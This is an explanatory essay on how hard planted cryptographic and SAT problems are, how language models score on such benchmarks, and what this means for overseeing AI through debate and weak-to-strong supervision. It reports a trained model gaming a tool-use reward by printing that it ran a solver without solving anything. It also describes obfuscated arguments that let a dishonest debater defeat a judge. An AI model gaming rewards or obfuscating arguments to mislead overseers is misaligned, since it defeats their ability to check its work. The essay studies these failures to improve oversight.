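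Nguyen (1999) noticed in *Cryptanalysis of the Goldreich-Goldwasser-Halevi Cryptosystem from Crypto '97* that adding 3 to every coordinate turns the errors, which are 3 or −3, into 6 or 0, so they disappear modulo 6. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the public key is 7 and the message is 20. The sender computes 7 × 20 − 3 = 137. The attacker adds 3 to get 140, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6. Since 7 leaves a remainder of 1, the message must also leave a remainder of 2.

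In higher dimensions this gives a system of linear equations that usually has only a few solutions. Once the attacker has the remainders, they can subtract their contribution and divide by 6, which leaves another nearest-point problem with errors of one half instead of 3. Nguyen solved the four smaller challenges and recovered an eighth of the message in dimension 400. He concluded that even a repaired version could not be both secure and practical. Researchers kept developing the idea anyway, and the online bibliography *GGH and its variants* lists proposed improvements up to 2012.

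### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations, and signing a message means solving them. The key's owner can solve them because a secret change of variables arranges the equations in two layers that are easy to solve in turn.

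Ward Beullens published faster attacks on Rainbow in 2020. The designers replied that all three versions still met NIST's requirements under their own model of the computing resources an attack needs. In February 2022, Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His program took 53 hours on average to recover a secret key for the smallest version submitted to the second round of NIST's competition.

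That version has 64 equations in 96 unknowns. Beullens chooses a random vector and uses it with the public key to form 64 linear equations. Because of the layers, a vector from the secret structure satisfies them about one time in 16. The linear equations eliminate 64 unknowns, which leaves 64 quadratic equations in 32 unknowns. A computer can solve these, and after some failed guesses it finds a secret vector that reveals the rest of the key. The designers had already enlarged the smallest version slightly for the third round, but the attack left the enlarged version far below its target too.

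SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys. It used elliptic curves, and the secret was a route from one curve to another through a long series of small steps. NIST advanced it to the fourth round of the competition on 5 July 2022. By the end of the month, Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, had broken it. (SIDH is the protocol on which SIKE's designers built it.)

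Finding a route from its two ends alone seems hard, but a SIKE user also publishes where the route takes two particular points, so that the other party can complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru used this extra information to test a guess for the first few steps. The test combines two curves into a more complicated object, follows a chain of maps, and checks whether the result splits into two curves again. By a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, it splits if the guess is right, and it almost never splits otherwise. An attacker can therefore find the secret a digit or two at a time. In the smallest version, the secret has 137 digits in base 3, so a few hundred tests replace a search among about 10^65 possibilities.

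### What happens to the scale

Cheaper hardware, better engineering and faster algorithms of the same kind make each level of a difficulty scale easier, but a test-maker can choose a higher level. The attack on SIKE left no higher level to choose. On one core, it took 62 minutes to break the smallest version, with a 434-bit prime p, and 20 hours 37 minutes to break the largest, with a 751-bit prime. Castryck and Decru (2023) say the best earlier general attack takes about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer. By that measure, the largest version should have taken about 2^79 times as long to break as the smallest, but it took only 20 times as long.

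Some structural attacks do less damage. Breaking Rainbow still takes exponential time, so larger keys could have restored its security, but they would have removed most of its advantage over an older scheme without the second layer. HAWK, which lost more than 40 bits of claimed security in July 2026, is a similar case. To find out whether larger problems are still hard after a new attack, a test-maker has to run the attack at several sizes and measure how the work grows.

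Extrapolating from solved instances works well when the new instance is only slightly larger and the method stays the same. From a 116-digit factorization, researchers predicted that factoring a 120-digit number with the quadratic sieve would take 950 mips-years, and it took 825. The same kind of extrapolation gave 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, at the low end of the range for the actual effort. For a 512-bit number, Atkins and colleagues estimated at least 500,000 mips-years with the quadratic sieve. They declined to make a firm prediction because the number field sieve might do better, and in 1999 a team used it to factor such a number in about 8,000 mips-years.

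A long series of records also shows how quickly hardware and software are improving. The team behind RSA-240 also solved a 795-bit discrete logarithm problem, a close relative of factoring. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a comparison with the previous 768-bit record. On the older machines, sieving for the 795-bit problem would have taken 25% less time than it had for the 768-bit one. Heninger, a member of the RSA-240 team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that regular records are needed to update advice on key sizes.

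But we can't use records to predict an attack that uses different information. Microsoft had published two small SIKE challenges, with primes of 182 and 217 bits. In 2021 Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one with a general search that took less than ten core-years on a university cluster. The same search should have taken about 400 times as much work on the larger challenge, which carried a $50,000 prize. Castryck and Decru's program solved the smaller challenge in four minutes and the larger one in six.

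Experts sometimes notice weak points that a forecast leaves out. Odlyzko says that knapsack systems attracted suspicion from the start, partly because anyone could learn one bit of information about the message by checking whether the numbers were odd or even. Nobody found a use for that bit, and the eventual attack worked differently. Before SIKE was broken, researchers had used its published points to attack versions with unusual parameters. Such signs are a reason to distrust a forecast, but they can't be turned into a number of years.

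### Errors in the other direction

In March 2021 Claus Peter Schnorr, a respected cryptographer, posted a paper on factoring that said "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem". He proposed searching for short vectors in lattices to find the relations that a sieve collects, and claimed that factoring an 800-bit number would take about 8.4 × 10^10 operations. A laptop could do that many in minutes, while factoring RSA-240, a 795-bit number, had taken about 1,000 core-years. Schnorr didn't publish the factors of any number that size. When Léo Ducas programmed the method, it failed to produce relations at anything like the claimed rate.

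A group in China revived the claim in December 2022 by combining Schnorr's method with a quantum optimiser. They factored a 48-bit number and suggested that 372 qubits might be enough for 2,048 bits. Their estimate depended on the same unproven behaviour of the lattice step. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that rumours in November 2026 of a break of 2,048-bit RSA also came to nothing.

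Real progress can lead to overconfident forecasts too. In 2007 a team factored a 307-digit number in 11 months. The number was about as long as a 1,024-bit RSA key, but its special form made it much easier to factor. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that researchers saw 1,024-bit RSA keys as the next hurdle, and the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra said it "might be a good idea to stay tuned". By September 2026, factoring of ordinary RSA numbers had reached only 896 bits.

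The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because people remember spectacular failures and rarely write about a forecast that was roughly right. NIST's competition gives a fairer sample, since its list of 69 schemes was set before anyone knew which would fail. According to Daniel J. Bernstein's 2023 count, known attacks had put about half of them below even the lowest security target. That failure rate is high, but it applies to new designs, many of which had received little attention. Diffie observed in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that the systems that still looked practical and secure were all very closely related.

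A scheme's age is some evidence that it is hard to break, but not dependable evidence. GGH was broken after two years, the basic Merkle–Hellman system after four, SIDH after 11 and Rainbow after 17. A scheme can also go unbroken because nobody has tried hard to break it.

### AI and the pace of revision

In 2026, AI systems contributed to several revisions of difficulty estimates. They helped speed up factoring software, found a better algorithm for factoring many keys together, exploited structure in lattice schemes and refuted the 27-year-old exponential time hypothesis.

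These examples suggest that years of survival will be a less useful measure of security. A scheme that has stood for ten years has withstood whatever effort a small group of specialists could spare. The attack on HAWK took a model about 60 hours, after two years of expert review. If older schemes have survived largely because nobody had time to try certain combinations of known tools, AI systems could expose many weaknesses quickly. The pace might then slow, because the remaining schemes would have survived a much more thorough search, or it might stay high if the systems keep inventing new methods. A few months of results aren't enough to tell which will happen, especially since laboratories have more reason to announce successes than failed attempts.

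Confidence in a problem's difficulty can change even when the numerical estimate doesn't. Anthropic said that its November result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, although the older attacks on the standards still take far less computation than the new one. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the new attack soon. Failed attacks can raise confidence. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only that would make us trust it more.

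### Reporting a difficulty

Anyone who publishes a score on a planted problem should give the date of the difficulty estimate, the best attack known at that time, and the margin between the work that attack requires and the computing available to the solver. Suppose a solver may use one core-year to factor a fresh 829-bit product of two primes. In 2020 the best public result for that length took 2,700 core-years, a margin of about 11 bits. If Lu is right that his sieving needs a tenth of the computing, the total falls to roughly 500 core-years and the margin to nine bits. Factoring the same number in one core-year would then be slightly weaker evidence of a new method.

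Past revisions suggest how large a margin to choose. A tenfold gain from engineering removes about three bits. The attack on HAWK removed 42, and better algorithms cut Rivest's estimate by about 58 bits in 17 years. No margin would have been enough for SIKE. A test-maker can guard against that kind of failure only by using several families of problems that don't depend on the same assumption, much as CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations. Publishing the instances and the solver's computing budget lets others recalculate the margin when a better attack appears.

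## What do language models' scores on such problems measure?

What a score measures depends on whether the model is allowed to run programs. If the model has to reason in text, its score mainly measures how long a calculation it can carry out without a mistake. If it can call an installed solver, its score depends mostly on the solver and the computing time available. In both cases, the scores show little about what a model could do beyond known methods, because most published tests use problems small enough for existing programs to solve almost instantly.

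### Random formulas across the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave models random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable, a range that includes the satisfiability threshold near 4.27. They used the solver MiniSAT to find out which formulas had a solution, rather than planting solutions. In one version, each clause described a diner's tastes, and the diner was content if the order included a dish he liked or left out one he disliked. The model had to find an order that suited everyone, or return empty lists if there was none.

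GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with few clauses or very many, but their scores dropped to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers, did better near the threshold than the others did on the easy formulas.

Ordinary solvers also take longest near the threshold, but the models' high scores on either side of it have a simpler explanation. With 10 variables and 20 clauses, about 7% of all assignments satisfy a typical formula, so a careless attempt often works. With 43 clauses, only about one assignment in 300 satisfies it. With 100 clauses, almost no formula has a solution, so a model that calls every long formula unsolvable is nearly always right. Hazra and colleagues found signs of both effects. Accuracy rose with the share of satisfying assignments for the models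 other than R1, whose accuracy stayed steady, and some models declared large formulas unsolvable because they looked complex. In the SimpleLogic puzzles, the answer could similarly be guessed from length.

Even the formulas near the threshold are easy for a computer at this size. Ten variables allow 1,024 assignments, and a program that tries them all, moving on at the first violated clause, makes about 8,200 clause checks in well under a millisecond. R1 could write at most 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, or about four per check, so it had to search more cleverly. Its written reasoning shows it working out forced values, backtracking after contradictions and trying other branches. Some of its mistakes were clerical, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, or treating a variable as still set after undoing that choice. It also sometimes gave up before exploring every branch.

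### A decline that length alone could produce

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built generators for 25 NP-complete problems in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC) and reported detailed results for ten models on 12 of them. Each instance is guaranteed to have a solution, which the model must write out and a program then checks. The problems have about ten levels of difficulty, with 90 instances at each. On 3-SAT, the scores of models run through online services fell from at least 80% at the lowest level to almost zero at the highest, except for DeepSeek-R1's, which fell more slowly but still ended at 15% or less.

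The 3-SAT levels run from 5 variables and 5 clauses to 80 variables and 80 clauses. One clause per variable is far below the threshold, and such formulas are logically easy at every size. If a variable appears only with a negation, or only without one, a solver can safely set it to satisfy all its clauses and remove them. This usually leaves more variables of the same kind, and repeating the step solves nearly all large random formulas with fewer than about 1.6 clauses per variable, so a patient person could solve the top level on paper.

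Each level has more clauses than the last for the model to handle without a mistake. If it gets each clause right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all 5 clauses in 86% of cases and all 80 in 9%, which is roughly the decline that Yang and colleagues observed. Because a constant error rate would produce much the same curve, the scores can't show a limit on the models' ability to search, though this doesn't prove that slips caused the decline.

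Other parts of NPPC show that a long input isn't the only obstacle. In the bandwidth problem, a model must order a network's points so that linked points are close together. The top level has only eight points, which allow 40,320 orderings, yet the models' scores still fell to around 10% or lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than half of the top-level problems that involved packing many strings into one short string, although the prompts were over 50,000 tokens long.

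The low scores at the highest levels are also partly a result of how Yang and colleagues set the levels. They chose the problem sizes by hand and calibrated them on models so that success was above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. Comparisons between models are still informative, but the main finding, that NPPC brings advanced models below 10%, is much less so.

### Correct verdicts without solutions

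In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 2,100 formulas of 4 to 50 clauses into stories, such as one about musicians choosing which genres to perform. A solver had determined which formulas were satisfiable. The models tested had to decide, without tools, whether all the conditions in a story could hold at once. Easy puzzles have fewer than 20 clauses and hard ones have more than 30.

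| Model | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles with a solution | Hard puzzles without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.1% | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.5% | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| o4-mini | 97.6% | 91.1% | 65.0% |

If every wrong answer was the opposite verdict, GPT-4o answered "satisfiable" to 81.1% of the hard puzzles that had a solution and to 81.1% of those that didn't, so its verdicts contained no information about which hard puzzles were solvable. o4-mini got 78.0% of all hard puzzles right. Wei and colleagues call its 65.0% on the unsolvable ones close to the random baseline of 50%, but this understates its ability, because it leaned towards "satisfiable", which lowered its score on unsolvable puzzles and raised it on solvable ones.

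Wei and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind correct verdicts. On solvable puzzles, o4-mini gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time but a valid assignment only 73.2%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 83.0% and 46.1%. GPT-4o did the checking, and people who reviewed 100 sampled puzzles found it 93% accurate. A test-maker who plants solutions can avoid giving credit for unsupported verdicts by requiring the assignment itself, as NPPC does.

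Newer models score higher. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026) reported 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna on a quarter of the SATBench puzzles, while o4-mini scored 89.4% on the full set in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the prompts and puzzles differed, and any model that could run code would have had a large advantage. Scores may also have little room to improve, since reviewers found that only 97% of a sample of SATBench's conditions were translated correctly from the formulas.

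Sun and Meel also used Enigmata, a collection of puzzles labelled easy, medium and hard. Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters, scored 47.0%, 33.2% and 24.2% on the three groups, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.0%, 72.3% and 73.2%. Qwen's scores fell as the labelled difficulty rose, but Sonnet 5's barely changed. Researchers who relied on these labels to study easy-to-hard generalization would credit Sonnet 5 with perfect transfer, even though the hard puzzles were no harder for it than the easy ones.

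### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had room for more. Yang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in NPPC. The Apple researchers took their results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

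Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author, published a reply within days. He objected that the list of moves for a large tower is too long for a model to write out. He also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet models were marked as failing them. When he asked the models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they could write it. Lawsen later said that he had meant his reply as a joke and that it contained errors.

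He was right about River Crossing, but the length of the solutions explains less of the models' failure on the Tower of Hanoi than he claimed. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model needs about 12 tokens to write a move, so the solution for 10 discs takes about 12,300 tokens. The Apple test allowed 64,000, and models were already failing at around 10 discs. The list of moves alone would not exceed the limit until 13 discs, when it would take about 98,000 tokens. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests. They found that models solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in stages.

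A long list of moves, like a long chain of squarings, is a severe test of reliability. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves for 10 discs. A program that generates the moves takes a few lines, and many textbooks print one. Neither task requires search, because a fixed rule determines every move. The two sides were measuring different abilities, and neither result indicates how a model would do on a problem without such a rule.

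Srivastava and colleagues try to avoid the length problem by keeping each puzzle small enough that its answer fits comfortably within the model's output. They tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task. On the ten hardest kinds, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.4%, Qwen2.5-72B 33.6% and Llama-3.3-70B 26.9%. They describe these ten as NP-complete, but the ten include the Tower of Hanoi and finding the best order for multiplying matrices, which has a fast textbook algorithm. The averages therefore mix search problems with long routine calculations.

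### Reasoning with code and with a solver

Letting a model run code removes much of the effect of a problem's length. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tried to make a task harder by lengthening the logical expressions a model had to evaluate, but the model's accuracy stayed high because it pasted the expression into a line of Python. They had to redesign the task, replacing some of the true-or-false values with statements the model had to judge for itself.

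Srivastava and colleagues report that on their hardest tasks, removing tools lowered accuracy by 17% for GPT-5, 28% for GPT-5-mini and 48% for GPT-5-nano. The smallest model lost the most, so the three models' accuracy differed much less when they had tools.

| What the model may use | What it has to do | What mainly limits the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Carry out every step of the search in writing | Length, copying errors and the choice of search method |
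| Code, but no solver | Write a search program and run it | Knowledge of algorithms, programming skill and computing time |
| Code and an installed solver | Translate the problem into the solver's format | The translation, then the solver and its computing time |

A model that can run code but has no solver can still write one. A basic backtracking program for 3-SAT takes about a page, and models have seen many examples in training. It would solve NPPC's largest published 3-SAT instances almost at once. The published levels stop at 80 variables for 3-SAT, 40 cities for the travelling salesman and 30 points for colouring a network, and existing solvers should handle all of these in seconds. Yang and colleagues argue that tools can't defeat their benchmark because no known program solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, but that argument applies only as instances grow without limit.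 NPPC's generators could make much larger instances, and scores on those would depend on how the programs scale.

Even an old model does very well with a solver. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the diners' preferences into a formula and pass it to the solver MiniSAT. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density. They note that a simple parser could have done this translation, because the preferences followed a fixed template.

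Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B to make such translations. They first showed it 1,260 worked examples with solver programs, then rewarded it for correct answers on SATBench puzzles and for giving the solver a formula equivalent to the original. Its score rose from 14.1% to 97.2%, above all three commercial models they tested. The starting score was low partly because fewer than a fifth of the model's answers were in a readable format. When Sun and Meel dropped the reward for an equivalent formula, the model's accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it sometimes got the small reward for running a tool by loading a solver and printing a message that it had done so, without solving anything.

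The 97.2% score shows that the model learned to translate stories into formulas. Most planted problems are given as formulas, so the model has nothing to translate. Two models that run the same solver for the same length of time will then score about the same, and both will score higher on a faster machine. As with factoring, a test-maker has to run the solver alone on the same machine to see what a model adds. A model might beat the solver alone by choosing better settings or, as in the AI-assisted factoring records, by speeding up the code.

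Unlike generators that plant their answers, SATBench and BeyondBench can only produce problems that existing programs can solve. SATBench takes its answers from a solver, and BeyondBench computes all the valid solutions to a problem before giving it to a model.

### Training on small puzzles and testing on large ones

The clearest early results on easy-to-hard generalization came from small recurrent networks, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly. In 2021 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained such networks to solve 9-by-9 mazes and to compute prefix sums for 32-bit strings. Here, computing prefix sums means determining, for each position in the string, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks could then solve 13-by-13 mazes and compute prefix sums for strings of more than 40 bits if they ran for more rounds than in training.

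But these networks got worse if they ran for too long. In 2022 Arpit Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues largely fixed this by giving the network the original problem again in every round and by training it to continue from partly finished work, so that it couldn't rely on the number of rounds. After training on the same small puzzles, the new networks solved most mazes of 59 by 59 cells and most strings of 512 bits.

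Both tasks have simple, fast algorithms. One pass through the string gives a prefix sum, and repeatedly filling in dead ends solves a maze without loops. A network that has learned such an algorithm needs only more rounds to solve a larger puzzle.

Even this kind of transfer depends on what "harder" means. In 2024 Brandon Knutson and colleagues found that networks that solved much larger mazes could fail on small ones that differed from the training mazes in another way. For instance, the starting point in the training mazes was always a dead end, and moving it elsewhere caused errors, so size was a reliable measure of difficulty only when everything else stayed the same.

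The best example for a family with no known efficient algorithm dates from 2018, when Daniel Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT, a network that passes messages between variables and clauses, on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The formulas came in pairs that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and one not, so counting clauses or literals was of little use. The training labels showed only whether each formula was satisfiable, but when the network correctly classified a satisfiable formula, the researchers could usually read a solution from its internal state. It solved about 70% of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables. When run for longer, it also solved some formulas with up to 200 variables, as well as small clique and graph-colouring problems translated into logic.

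NeuroSAT did transfer from easy to hard instances of an NP-complete problem, but only up to sizes that ordinary solvers handle in a fraction of a second. Its success rate fell as the formulas grew, and it was never competitive with those solvers. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a search method that carries over to larger instances, but not that such a method can solve instances that known programs can't.

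Other results that look similar test something else. Sun and Meel's model improved from 24.2% to 50.1% on the hard Enigmata puzzles after training on SATBench, but it had learned to use solvers, which did the searching. The neural networks that attack LWE train on equations that share the secret they must recover, so they can succeed without carrying a method over from easier secrets to harder ones.

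## Does this difficulty resemble that of the work people must oversee?

In most respects it doesn't. Research plans, large programs and policy advice are hard to oversee because people can't easily tell good work from bad, whereas anyone can check a factorization in a moment. The difficulty of planted problems most resembles that of finding a flaw in a long argument, which can be as hard as finding a secret factor.

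### Cheap checks and partial credit

When an answer is easy to check, the solver can check it too. A system that proposes two factors can multiply them and discard a wrong answer before anyone sees it, and training on factoring never rewards an answer that only looks right. But people who mark research reports miss some errors and reward the reports that contain them, so a system trained on their marks can learn to make more of those errors. Its factoring score can't show whether it has learned to do this.

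The maker can also ask a question whose answer the solver can't check. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali based a 1982 encryption scheme on deciding whether a number is the remainder when some square is divided by a given modulus. With a modulus of 77, 4 qualifies because 2² = 4, but 6 doesn't, because squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. The maker knows that 7 is a factor of 77 and can tell at once. The Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute, is the same for 4 and 6, and for a large modulus nobody knows a fast way to tell such numbers apart without the factors. A solver who guesses can't confirm the guess, but the maker can still mark it. This reproduces one feature of work that is hard to check, but it leaves out the explanation that might persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer, and the score again depends on the ability to factor.

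Planted problems also offer few ways to reward partial progress. A supervisor can reward a researcher for a sharper question or a useful negative result, but the number field sieve yields no digits of a factor until its last step. A checker can count the satisfied clauses in a 3-SAT formula, but a random assignment already satisfies seven eighths of all the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share for every satisfiable formula. An assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses can also be far from the planted one.

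This objection matters more for training than for testing. A system trained on hard instances learns nothing from the reward if it never solves one. In a study of easy-to-hard generalization, however, the system learns from easy instances, and the researcher only needs to score its answers to the hard ones. A bundle of small puzzles gives finer scores, but these only count finished pieces and don't show whether an unfinished idea is promising or hopeless.

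### Knowledge the model already has

Some of the most encouraging results on supervising stronger systems depend on what those systems have already learned. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 did better than that model. It came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to keep its confident answers where they differed from the labels. Results were weaker on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers' explanation was that GPT-4 could already represent the relevant distinctions, so the labels only had to indicate which one they wanted.

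*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on this effect. These limits come mainly from the quality of the weak teacher and from the training objective, because a student trained too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. In one setting, under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

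A model hasn't learned the factors of a new 600-digit number, so no labels can elicit them. It may still have learned a method for finding them, and training on small numbers could teach it to use that method on larger ones. Planted problems can therefore test whether a skill extends to harder instances. Overseers also need models to disclose information they have, such as a security hole in their own code, and planted problems can't test that. A researcher could test disclosure by training a model on the factors of certain numbers, then asking someone without the factors to get the model to reveal them. The researcher could check the answers exactly, but the model would be recalling facts from its training rather than reporting a judgement it had formed.

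### Large formulas that are easy and small ones that aren't

Engineers translate questions about circuits and programs into logic formulas, and these formulas behave very differently from random ones. Vardi (2010) noted that solvers routinely handled formulas with over a million variables, although no solver could handle certain artificial formulas with a few hundred. By 2021, solvers could handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* (Ganesh and Vardi, 2020) is a book chapter about this gap between theory and practice.

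Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses values and follows their consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. One such clause may rule out a large part of the search in an industrial formula, but the clauses learned from a random formula tend to be long and rule out little.

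Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, looked for the structure that makes the difference. They linked variables that share a clause, divided them into closely linked communities, and divided those again. A program could use measures of this hierarchy to sort formulas into five classes, including random, verification and cryptographic ones, with about 99% accuracy. The cryptographic class included hash preimage problems, so a planted formula of this kind is easy to tell from one that comes from checking a circuit.

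But a difference in structure does not necessarily explain a difference in difficulty. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that SAT stays NP-hard even for formulas that divide well into communities.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how difficulty grows in real engineering problems. Each formula encodes whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K steps, using K copies of the circuit's logic, each joined to the next. They varied K from 1 to 100 in each of 766 families, giving 76,600 formulas. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148. The remaining 17 fitted none of these patterns. These are best fits over a limited range, and the researchers had switched off some of the solver's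 usual features, so the proportions could differ in ordinary use.

About a fifth of these real families became exponentially harder, even though engineers had designed the circuits. Community structure was equally strong in the linear and exponential families, and two other standard measures also failed to separate them. The families did differ in how briefly a solver could summarize the parts of a formula it had finished. Suppose one part contains (x or y) and (not x or y). Then y must be true whatever x is. If the next part shares only y with the first, the solver can keep the fact that y is true and never return to x. Zhang and colleagues call a series of such summaries, passed from part to part, a proofdoor. In the linear families, the summaries were short and the solver usually derived them in order. In the exponential families, the summaries the researchers sampled grew exponentially.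 When they scrambled easy formulas, the summaries got longer and the solver slowed down.

Proofdoors exist only for formulas without a solution, so they don't directly measure formulas with a planted one. But they suggest what randomly planted problems lack. People usually build programs and research projects from parts with only a few connections between them, and much of the skill is in finding parts they can settle and then leave alone. A random formula near the satisfiability threshold has no such parts. A system could therefore fail on small planted formulas and still be very good at research. However, nobody has measured research tasks this way, so their likeness to industrial formulas is only an analogy.

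### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate is a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. Each side breaks its argument into smaller claims. The debaters then break up one disputed claim in the same way, and repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Proponents hope that an honest debater can always lead the judge to the false claim.

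*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports trials of this method with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that contained a fatal error but no clue to its location. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They use the unfactored number RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. An honest debater says the number has prime factors and supports this with a primality test, which can prove that a number is composite without finding a factor. For example, if 77 were prime, dividing 2^76 by 77 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 9, so 77 isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no factor below some number X and none above it, and therefore has no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which.

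Asking for more detail doesn't help. Suppose the debaters consider only candidates up to the square root of RSA-2048, where exactly one factor lies, and keep splitting the range in half. A debater who could always pick the half containing the factor would factor RSA-2048 in about 1,024 splits, but one who picks at random will almost certainly end at a true claim, such as that a particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge will then side with the dishonest debater.

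Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. To build one, the dishonest debater looks for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They assert that claim, then repeat the process. After many rounds, either the claim under dispute happens to be true or the debater has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

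Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them. Less than half of the structure took around 30 claims, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to decide correctly. If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random finds the error only 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite several.

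This is the best reason to think planted problems are relevant to oversight. Finding the flaw means searching a huge space without guidance. A researcher who plants the flaw knows where it is, even though neither debater does, and can therefore measure, without trusting the judge, how often a debate reaches the right verdict. But the evidence that natural arguments can be this hard to check comes from a small number of debates between people. Theorists have also proved that hidden behaviour in a model can be as hard to detect as a cryptosystem is to break.

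### Betting on the doubtful steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the second debater's task. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to state how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover wins an amount proportional to the estimator's error if the bet is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong.

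Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the flaw. If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, betting that 90% is too low gains it 0.1 every time.

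Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover's strategy, there is an estimator that can compete with the prover using computing power not too far above the prover's. Their bound still allows a large gap, because it includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) when each claim splits into q smaller ones. That factor is 128 when q is 2 and about ten billion when q is 10.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being right, ρ is 1,000. The protocol can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. A prover therefore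 can't show that a number is prime by listing ranges that contain no factors, even though the argument would be correct, and has to find a more stable proof.

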